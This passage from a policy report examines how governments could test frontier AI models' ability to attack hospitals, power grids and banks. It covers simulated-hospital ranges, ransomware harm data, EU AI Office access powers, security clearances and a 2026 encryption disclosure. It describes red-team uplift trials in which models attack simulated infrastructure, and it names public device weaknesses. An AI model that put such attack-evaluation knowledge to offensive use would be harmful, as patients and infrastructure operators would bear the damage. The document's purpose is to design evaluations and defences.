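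The manufacturers' results are hard to compare. MDIC's *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing* (2026), a notice from a consortium that works with the FDA, says the industry has lacked consistent, widely accepted methods and that approaches vary by vendor. The consortium released a guide to better practice in June. If the FDA asked every manufacturer to repeat its tests with a frontier model, the varying methods could easily hide differences between models.

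The FDA has laboratories. Its *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories* describes about 150 research projects on medical devices and a division that covers imaging, diagnostics and software reliability. About a decade ago, ExecutiveGov reported that the FDA had built a laboratory to screen devices for flaws with Defensics, a commercial tool that sends a device malformed data and watches for failures. It is unclear whether the FDA still does this, and automated screening is in any case much narrower than an attack by a skilled intruder, who would choose a target and combine several flaws.

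Outsiders found some of the best-known flaws in medical devices. An independent researcher published weaknesses in Hospira infusion pumps in 2015, and a research firm found flaws in St. Jude pacemakers in 2016. The FDA has issued alerts about such flaws since 2013, and a tester could use them to choose realistic weaknesses for a simulated hospital. The alerts also show how much the difficulty of an attack can vary. An attacker could interfere with one family of Medtronic insulin pumps only by being near the patient while the pump was pairing with another device, so a model working over the internet would need help from someone nearby. A flaw in Axeda, a remote-access program, affected devices from several manufacturers, so one test of that program would provide information about all of them.

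In the cases it lists, the FDA knows of no cyber incident that injured or killed a patient, and of no deliberate targeting of a device in clinical use. The documented harm from attacks on hospitals comes mostly from ransomware, which locks staff out of their systems. A government that could run only one hospital test should probably start with ransomware rather than a hijacked pump. But the lack of known device attacks is poor evidence about the future, because few criminals have had the skill to attack a pump and a frontier model might supply it.

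### ARPA-H and the simulated hospitals

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is the part of the department closest to having a realistic test environment. In May 2024 it asked for proposals for UPGRADE, a programme to find and repair flaws in hospital equipment automatically. Andrew Carney, who manages the programme, described its central idea, a digital replica of a hospital's network, as a kind of "gym" for trying out changes, in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024). Under ARPA-H's original plan, the system would do the following:

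1. It would probe a model of the hospital for weak software.
2. It would obtain or write a patch and test it on the model.
3. It would install the patch with as little interruption as possible to the devices in use.

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million. The last column of this table is inferred from the teams' stated aims.

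| Main work | Team leaders | Possible use in a frontier-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of devices or of a whole hospital's equipment | Georgia Tech, Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University | The target |
| Simulation of how disruption and updates affect patients and staff | Siemens Healthineers | The measure of harm |
| Finding flaws, in two cases by imitating expert hackers | Hawksbill, HRL, Red Balloon Security | A comparison with existing tools |
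| Repairing flaws | Aarno Labs, Galois, Trail of Bits | A hardened target for repeat attacks |

The programme was still new in 2026. Vanderbilt announced its award of up to $7 million in February. In June, *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) reported a budget of $6.9 million for the first phase of that company's project. Payments depend on each team meeting its milestones, so some replicas may never be finished.

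Nobody appears to have reported using a frontier model to attack one of these simulated hospitals. ARPA-H's descriptions of the ten projects, Vanderbilt's and Siemens' announcements, and press coverage of the programme mention no such attack. The closest use of language models is by Vanderbilt's team, which plans to have them build virtual devices automatically from user manuals and public source code, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026).

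Replicas built from manuals could give misleading results if someone later used them to test an AI model's ability to attack devices. Such a replica may behave like the real pump when a nurse presses a button, which is enough to check whether a patch disrupts a ward. But it may lack the programming mistake that lets an intruder take over the real pump, because manuals don't describe mistakes, and it may contain new mistakes of its own. A model that failed against the replica might therefore succeed against the real device, or the reverse. To avoid this, a tester could run the manufacturer's actual software inside the simulation, or repeat a sample of the successful attacks on real pumps and monitors, as the energy laboratories could do with breakers.

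ARPA-H also funds useful tools at UC San Diego, through a $9.5 million award for research on preventing and limiting ransomware attacks. The university's researchers built CRASHCART, a portable replacement for a hospital's computers that includes health records, radiology and laboratory systems and runs on its own wireless network. In a drill at the medical school's simulation centre, the team set it up in 42 minutes. CRASHCART is meant to keep a hospital running after an attack, but a tester could also attack a copy of it, away from patients. The university's cybersecurity centre also looks for flaws in medical devices and has run an exercise in which a clinician treated acutely ill intensive-care patients without records, imaging or communications.

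The centre also has experience with randomised trials, which uplift tests need. Over eight months, it sent ten simulated phishing emails to each of nearly 20,000 hospital employees and found that recent security training did not make people better at spotting them. Researchers could adapt this design by having people write some of the emails with a frontier model and others without it. The trial would cover only the first step of an attack, but it would measure uplift against real hospital staff at little risk.

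### Why hospitals are hard to copy

James Weimer, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, points out that hospitals use thousands of devices that "vary radically in their hardware and software stacks". Public information about them varies just as much. A scanner, a bedside monitor and a pharmacy cabinet in the same hospital may come from different decades and companies, and each may exchange data with the central records system in its own way. A substation also has many components, but its engineers usually have a drawing of how they connect.

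A realistic copy of a hospital also has to include old versions of software with their old flaws. Critical security updates take an average of 491 days to reach hospital equipment, according to figures in the Siemens announcement that Hodson reports, so a copy built from new, fully updated equipment would be harder to attack than a real hospital. Siemens sells both the equipment and services to maintain it, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, though slow patching is a familiar complaint.

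American law restricts the use of identifiable patient records, so testers would normally have to remove identities from any records they put in the copy, or invent the patients. Invented records are good enough for a ransomware test, where the attacker only needs files to lock. They are less suitable for testing whether a model could alter records unnoticed, because a false allergy or a changed dose is easy to miss only if the rest of the record looks as untidy as a real one.

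Hospitals also depend on people and procedures that a computer network does not show. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries, searched patient and medical forums on Reddit, and found 316 harms to patients. Some came from equipment that few cyber range designers would think to include, such as door locks that kept staff from patients and ward alarms that stopped working. More than half of the harms came from Reddit, where people may misremember or exaggerate, and the counts do not show how common each harm is. The list of harms is still a good checklist for anyone building a simulated hospital.

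### A month without computers in San Diego

On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected an organisation with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds in San Diego County. Staff lost electronic records and imaging systems, went back to paper, and sent ambulances elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby hospitals that were not attacked.

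| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median emergency stay of patients later admitted | 614 minutes | 822 minutes | 680 minutes |
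| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

The study has no comparison group from an unaffected region, and the number of patients stayed high after the attack ended. Some of the increase was probably due to something else. Daily visits during the attack were 15% higher than in the month before, but about 10% higher than the average of the months before and after. The rise in patients who left without being seen is harder to attribute to other causes, because their number more than doubled and then fell.

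Brain scans for stroke patients did not get slower even though the neighbouring hospitals saw twice as many strokes. Staff apparently protected the most urgent cases while everyone else waited longer. A test that measured harm only by stroke scans would have missed those longer waits.

Patients with cardiac arrest seem to have fared much worse. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied the same two sites over the same weeks in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals*. Before the attack, four of ten people whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived with good brain function. During the attack only one of 22 did, and afterwards five of 12 did. UC San Diego describes this as a tenfold fall in the chance of a good recovery.

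This large fall is based on very few patients. By the Wilson method, one in 22 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 1% to 22%, and four in ten with 17% to 69%. If nothing had changed, a difference this big would occur about 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The result also depends on the outcome measured. Four patients left hospital alive in each period, and the difference in survival rates (40% against 18%) was not statistically significant. Pham and colleagues lacked full data on ambulance journeys and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation, so they could not establish that diverted ambulances caused the deaths.

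### What a hospital test should count

Delay is a better basic unit than the number of locked computers. During the San Diego attack, the two neighbouring hospitals had no locked computers, but the 1,722 emergency patients they admitted had a median stay in the emergency department 208 minutes longer than before. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 6,000 extra patient-hours. This is only a rough estimate of the scale because medians can't be added up like averages.

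An hour's delay harms some patients much more than others, so a test should report delays separately for each patient group. Straw and colleagues distinguish patients for whom minutes or hours are decisive, such as those with a stroke or major trauma, from patients who depend on digital systems and can decline quickly without them, such as those with cancer or diabetes. Radiotherapy, for example, can't continue on paper when the machine that delivers it stops. For patients in this second group, a test should run for days of simulated time.

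How long an outage lasts may matter even more than whether the attack succeeds. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% a day at infected British hospitals in 2017, while activity across the whole health service did not change significantly. It found no rise in deaths. But the worm stopped spreading within a day and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly, whereas San Diego's hospitals needed four weeks to recover.

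For example, suppose a red team measures a new model's uplift by attacking a simulated hospital. In ten attacks without the model, the team disables the brain scanner twice, for 12 hours each time. With the model, the team succeeds four times and also destroys the backups, so each outage lasts ten days.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
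| Length of each outage | 12 hours | 240 hours |
| Average outage per attempt | 2.4 hours | 96 hours |
| Suspected stroke patients affected per attempt, at two a day | 0.2 | 8 |

The success rate doubles, but the average outage is 40 times longer. (Two suspected strokes a day is close to the rate at neighbouring San Diego hospitals before the attack.) A test that ended when the attacker gained control would measure the doubling but not the longer outages. The testers should therefore let the attack continue until the defenders have restored the systems, and have clinicians decide which patients could safely wait.

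They could record which systems failed and for how long, then feed those times into a separate model of patients and staff, like the one Siemens is developing, instead of simulating every patient during the attack. Extending that model to neighbouring hospitals and ambulance services would capture the kind of harm that Dameff and colleagues found. Its predictions would need checking against real incidents, but few hospitals have published figures as detailed as San Diego's.

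### The British alternative

Britain could combine the necessary skills more easily than the United States. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has a cyber team that monitors its networks. AISI has the models and experience with cyber ranges, though it has not published a range based on a hospital. The two may already cooperate in private. National hospital statistics, which Ghafur and colleagues used to study WannaCry, would help testers estimate how an outage would affect patients across the country.

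A British hospital test would also have to include outside suppliers. In 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for hospitals in London. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death after the hospitals cancelled transfusions and operations. A replica of only a hospital's own network would have left out the computers the attackers used.

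## The European Union's AI Office and other national institutes

The European Union can demand access to AI models, whereas AISI and CAISI rely on developers agreeing to hand them over. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse access. But it has few technical staff for this work, and the EU waited months in 2026 for a model that AISI had tested that spring.

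### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among these risks. Developers have to assess and reduce the risks themselves, and the AI Office checks their work. Its main powers escalate:

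1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's normal programming interface or by other technical means.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

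The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the package was still under negotiation. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the final version gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. These systems probably include agents capable of hacking, such as Claude Code.

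None of this guarantees that the AI Office will test a model before release. The developer has to evaluate the model before putting it on the EU market. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, the developer should also bring in qualified outside evaluators and send their reports to the AI Office. But the Act sets aside no period for the AI Office's own tests, whereas Executive Order 14409 allows American agencies up to 30 days. The AI Office's powers may also be weaker over a model that is not yet on the EU market. A developer that offered a model only to selected American organisations could argue that the EU's rules did not apply.

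### Contracts and staff

The AI Office has hired outside help. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice that shares the law's name, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, including cyber offence, and the sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure for testing agents. The notice asks the cyber contractor to:

- hold workshops with the AI Office on how attacks might unfold and how much risk is too much
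- build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use
- fit existing public tests into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods
- carry out more complex work on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

The last item lets the AI Office commission measurements of uplift, which most government tests lack. The whole tender is worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*, or about €1.5 million per lot if the Commission split it evenly. The hypothetical trial on two simulated banks would cost about $1.15 million in people's time alone, so the cyber lot could pay for roughly one such trial if the contractor did little else. The notice organises the work by type of risk and does not mention banks, hospitals or power grids.

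The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The cyber contractor's work should be similar. The AI Office was consulting specialists on hacking tests before the contracts. Irregular's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025) describes an April 2025 meeting in Brussels with participants from more than 50 organisations.

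Accounts of the AI Office's staffing differ. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the team that began enforcement in August at 36. The two figures may count different groups. Either way, the same people have to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as hacking. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

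The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who specialises in the verification and control of AI-enabled systems. These advisers can judge whether a test is sound, but they cannot replace a full-time team that builds cyber ranges and runs attacks.

### Five months from announcement to access

Before its powers took effect, the EU could do little to get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI had already tested the model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission asked for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI offered the AI Office a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get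 access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warning that the Commission would use the powers it would gain in August to get Mythos if it needed to.

Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. In June the US export restriction cut off the model for everyone outside the United States. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). ENISA received Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in September, three months after the model's release to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)) and five months after Anthropic announced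 Mythos Preview.

At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' time horizons on hacking tasks would slightly more than double in five months.

ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its public release on 3 September. The Commission thanked Anthropic for "constructive collaboration", so it probably obtained Mythos 5 by agreement rather than by formal order. The enforcement powers may still have helped, because Anthropic knew the Commission could soon demand access. But the AI Office's legal power to demand access remains largely untried, and its first use may be slow if the developer contests it.

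Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA can use the model only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that AISI did not get it either. Defensive use would let ENISA search European software for flaws, but it might not let the agency attack a simulated hospital to see how much the model helps a criminal. The public doesn't know whether the versions ENISA is testing have the developers' filters on. Both tests began after the models' first release, so they could not have influenced that release, and ENISA appears to have published no results from either.

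### ENISA and the national cyber agencies

ENISA mainly advises. It coordinates with national cyber agencies, publishes guidance and supports product certification, but it has no enforcement powers over AI developers. In July ENISA (2026) published its view of frontier AI, based on consultations and outside research rather than its own model tests. It recommended EU-wide benchmarks that would test models on cyber ranges, measure how well they exploit flaws, and simulate multi-step attacks. These would be a good basis for a European test, though the proposal doesn't distinguish between industries.

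According to the note, an unnamed organisation told ENISA that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day, roughly 90 times the previous daily rate. This is much weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group, because the organisation may have put more people on the search at the same time. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack. But even if the tools accounted for a small share of the increase, the gain would be large.

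Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was talking to Anthropic about Mythos in April. The talks gave the BSI an understanding of how the model works but no direct access to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI may have received access since then, but its cyber expertise and good contacts with the developer were not enough to get the model in time.

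In early 2025, France created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation that includes its cyber agency, ANSSI. INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory, so France can combine ANSSI's knowledge of attacks with other partners' experience of measurement. France also joined a 2025 international test of AI agents that included hacking.

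### A platform for defenders and a tester for 2027

In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out two separate projects to fill the gap.

| | Secure testing platform | EU evaluation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Due | Last quarter of 2026 | 2027 |
| Who runs it | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | An organisation or group that the Commission will support through an open call |
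| Purpose | To learn how well AI helps defenders | To assess a model's risks and the developer's safeguards |
| Access to models | Participants bring their own accounts and pay their own costs | Not specified |
| Environments | Simulated critical infrastructure, using existing cyber ranges where possible | Not specified |

The platform is the more useful of the two for sector knowledge. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026) names finance, energy and health among the industries whose operators the platform should help. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre plan to build new cyber ranges only for industries that lack one. Companies can contribute their own environments in return for summaries of the results, so a bank or grid operator could supply realistic detail that public testers rarely have.

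But the Commission expressly excludes evaluating general-purpose models under the AI Act from the platform's purpose. It argues that measuring a model's usefulness to defenders takes different skills and resources from measuring the risks it poses. This is partly true, since a defender needs to know how many false alarms a model raises, which hardly matters to an attacker. However, both tests need a replica of the same substation or hospital systems, which is often the expensive part. The 2027 evaluator could save months by testing models' attacks on the platform's ranges, if the companies that supplied them agreed.

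The evaluator would also need better access to models than the platform offers, because participants who log in with their own accounts will usually get the same filtered version as other customers.

By the time the EU's evaluator opens, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. ENISA expected in its June draft that open-weight models might match the frontier models of the time within nine to twelve months, or between March and June 2027, and AISI's measurements suggest a shorter gap. The AI Office could order the model's withdrawal, but that would do little about copies people already had.

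The Commission is also preparing a "blueprint" for access to advanced models. It will suggest who should get access and what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws it, as happened in June. This guidance will not be binding on developers.

### Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all set up AI safety institutes in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. They differ a good deal in where they sit:

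- *Japan* placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also trains engineers to defend industrial plants, using working models of them.
- *Singapore* gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Another Singaporean university runs small water-treatment and electric-power plants for security experiments.
- *Canada* promised C$50 million over five years and pays for much of its institute's research through outside scientists.
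- *South Korea* put its institute in a government laboratory for electronics and telecommunications.
- *Australia* put its institute in the government department responsible for industry and science.

Japan and Singapore therefore have industrial test equipment nearby, which is valuable for energy tests, but it is unclear whether anyone has connected a frontier model to it.

All five countries took part in a joint test of AI agents that ended in July 2025, as did Britain, France, Kenya and the European Commission. The organiser was the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the half on hacking. The participants ran both open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks.

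The institutes ran the exercise mainly to learn how to test agents consistently, and they put less weight on the models' scores. That was a sensible first step, but the exercise used generic public benchmarks and did not simulate a particular bank, hospital or grid. It also took place nine months before Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to what the institutes can do with the models of late 2026.

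### Dividing the sectors between institutes

Small institutes can't each build realistic copies of a bank, a hospital and a grid, but each could specialise in one sector and share the results. Suppose each environment took a team five months to build, as Zero Energy did. If six institutes each built all three, they would need 18 environments and 90 team-months of work. If each built only one, with two institutes covering each sector, they would need six environments and 30 team-months. They would save the same proportion of work whenever the tests needed rebuilding.

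Energy is the easiest sector to divide this way because utilities around the world buy from the same manufacturers. Zhou and colleagues tested controllers from four companies, which are based in Germany, France and Japan. Since the models' success varied so much by make, each country could test its own manufacturers' equipment, and the manufacturers would probably trust a local institute with their designs more readily.

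Institutes could also pool trial participants. The hypothetical electricity distributor needed 78 specialists for its uplift trial, far more than most countries could find, but six institutes could recruit 13 each. They would have to give everyone the same version of the model and the same network, and randomize participants within each country so that a difference in skill between, say, Korean and Canadian engineers was not mistaken for an effect of the model. Pooling is less useful for automated runs on software ranges, because one institute can easily repeat those.

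The most serious objection is access to the models. If Europe had been responsible for testing energy systems in April 2026, nobody would have tested Mythos Preview on a grid until the autumn at the earliest. Having two institutes per sector helps if one developer is slow with one country, but not if a single government order cuts off every foreign institute at once, as the US restriction did in June.

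Institutes can partly avoid this by moving the test instead of the model. A specialist institute in Singapore could send a copy of its simulated power company to AISI or CAISI, which would run the model on it and return the scores. This works for software, but not for physical equipment such as turbines. The institute running the test would also need help from the people who built the simulation, or it might mistake a fault in the copy for a failure of the model.

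Secrecy makes test environments harder to share. A copy of a country's real grid shows where that grid is weak, and few governments would give one to eight others. A fictional utility built from common commercial equipment is much safer to share, though it is still sensitive if the model being tested finds a new flaw in that equipment. Institutes could share fictional environments widely and run tests on real network plans only within their own countries.

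Some duplication is useful because a second measurement can expose a problem with the first, as the mismatched scores for GLM-5.2 did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* urges the EU to complement its partners' work and not duplicate it, which is good advice for building ranges. For testing, though, two institutes per sector is a better minimum than one, even if the second only repeats a sample of the first one's runs.

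Financial testing is much harder to divide between countries, because central banks run different settlement systems and national rules determine who can approve a payment and how quickly a bank can reverse it. A Canadian test could show how a model moves through a bank's office network, but it would be less useful for judging whether a false payment would settle in euros. European supervisors could supply much of that local detail from the penetration tests they already oversee. Hospital testing falls in between, because hospitals buy many of the same scanners and pumps but connect them to different national record systems.

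## Clearances, model access and the sharing of results

Countries or agencies that divide the testing have to share models, secrets and results with one another. Clearance rules and the developers' own interests can interrupt this sharing at several points. In December 2026 the American and British governments both knew which encryption two AI companies had found to be weak, but the public got only a general warning.

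### Which parts of a test need a clearance

A security clearance is a government's permission for a particular person to see classified information. Three parts of a sector test usually require one:

- *Threat intelligence.* A report on how a foreign group breaks into power companies may reveal how a spy agency found out.
- *Undisclosed flaws that the government holds.* Companies handle unfixed flaws every day under ordinary confidentiality agreements, but officials may classify one that an intelligence agency found.
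- *The benchmark.* Executive Order 14409 makes the American benchmark classified, so nobody without a clearance can help build it or check it for mistakes.

Testers can do most of the other work openly. Engineers can build a fictional bank or utility from commercial products, and researchers can recruit participants, run the model and time the attacks. AISI's Zero Energy range and PNNL's model water plant both led to public results.

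In the United States, a federal agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. In recent years a secret clearance has typically taken four or five months and a top-secret one about eight, though the times vary a good deal. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' time horizons on hacking tasks would more than triple in eight months. An agency therefore has to clear its specialists long before it knows which model they will test. It also needs a secure room for them to work in, which can easily take a year to build and get approved.

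Hospitals, banks and utilities probably have few staff with security clearances, though public counts are hard to find. Large banks hire former intelligence officers, and the Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored clearances for some security managers in private companies. A rural hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to find a sponsor, and it has no secure room for reading classified reports.

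US clearances are also normally open only to citizens, which is a problem for an industry that employs experts from all over the world. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that the NSA may require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. A similar rule for infrastructure tests could exclude the person who knows a system best, such as a German engineer who works on Siemens controllers.

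### From the developer to a small hospital

Suppose a classified American test shows that a new model can get from a supplier's remote-maintenance connection to a hospital's infusion pumps. To protect patients, the finding has to pass through several hands:

1. *Developer to tester.* The developer supplies the unreleased model voluntarily, so it can refuse or deliver the model too late.
2. *Tester to developer.* The agencies share their assessment "as appropriate". If they do, the developer can try to block this kind of attack before release.
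3. *Tester to sector agency.* The order guarantees the health department no role, so the testers have to decide to tell it. The officials who hear the finding need clearances.
4. *Sector agency to hospitals.* The agency that classified the finding normally has to approve an unclassified version before the health department can send it out.
5. *Hospital to equipment.* Someone at the hospital has to notice the warning, work out that it applies to the hospital's own pumps, and act.

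The health department receives the full finding, but the hospital receives only advice. This may be enough, since the hospital doesn't need to know how the attack works or how the model scored to follow advice to disconnect remote maintenance when nobody is using it. The government also has ways to send such advice. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), operators in the 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors can get free federal services, including incident response and tailored threat intelligence.

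The NSA may have its own reason to hold a finding back, since hospitals or power stations in a country it spies on may use the same equipment. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this procedure favours secrecy. An NSA test on industrial controllers could reveal a flaw that the agency's own analysts would like to keep.

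### The encryption warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. By 7 December, different groups had learned very different amounts:

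| Group | What it had learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The findings, from the companies themselves |
| Britain's NCSC | Enough, through classified channels, to call the discovery new and valid |
| Cloudflare, a large internet company | The contents of a briefing, according to its chief executive |
| Operators of the most sensitive US government networks | Which encryption methods to remove, and that they should hurry |
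| Banks, hospitals and utilities in general | That some cryptography in use is weaker than experts had thought |

The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued the public warning in a joint statement on 2 December. They said the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They also reminded companies in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors of their responsibility to provide secure services, but did not tell them which algorithms to worry about. The NSA published more detailed guidance the same day, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors.

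Britain's position shows that an ally can do little with a secret it has received. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the discovery to journalists but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. When asked why the details were secret, he referred the questions to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If an American test found a weakness in hospital pumps, the NCSC might likewise know about it for months without being able to warn British hospitals in useful detail.

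The governments also gave different advice. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST urged organisations generally to speed up aggressively and promised an earlier date for retiring the old methods. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. The advice can be reconciled because it covers different systems, but a bank with offices in both countries had to reconcile it without knowing the facts.

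On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts as saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted its operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack that works on ordinary computers against a common family of 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier then said he had heard from a reliable source that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

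Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist who collected these accounts, worries that panic will lead to a hasty upgrade that takes down important systems. The experts who know the truth are reportedly sworn to secrecy. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking publicly on its behalf.

The companies and agencies had good reason to withhold the method, but withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. Operators need the names to decide what to replace first, and the NSA's own guidance gave outsiders a strong hint about which algorithms were affected. However, the names would also show a foreign laboratory with a capable model where to search, and officials may have judged that this would be enough for it to repeat the discovery.

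The same vagueness would probably do more harm after a sector test. A replacement for the weak encryption already exists, and large technology companies can deliver it to most people through automatic updates. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Most infusion pumps and turbine controllers cannot receive automatic updates, so their owners would need a specific warning. The developers in the December case also found the flaws themselves, so the case is little evidence of how well the government shares results from its own tests.

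### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* by Mingyan Liu, covers testing models and choosing trusted partners. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error.

Liu's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint FFRDCs, the government-sponsored research centers that include most of the energy laboratories, as independent assessors. The proposal names four candidates:

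- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four already have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies that built the benchmark. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement resembles FedRAMP, the US system in which outside assessors inspect a cloud service before federal agencies authorise its use.

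However, the job requires more than independence from developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that FFRDCs depend on federal support. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center's staff would be checking their sponsor's work. An energy laboratory would be a better choice because a different department funds it and its staff know industrial equipment.

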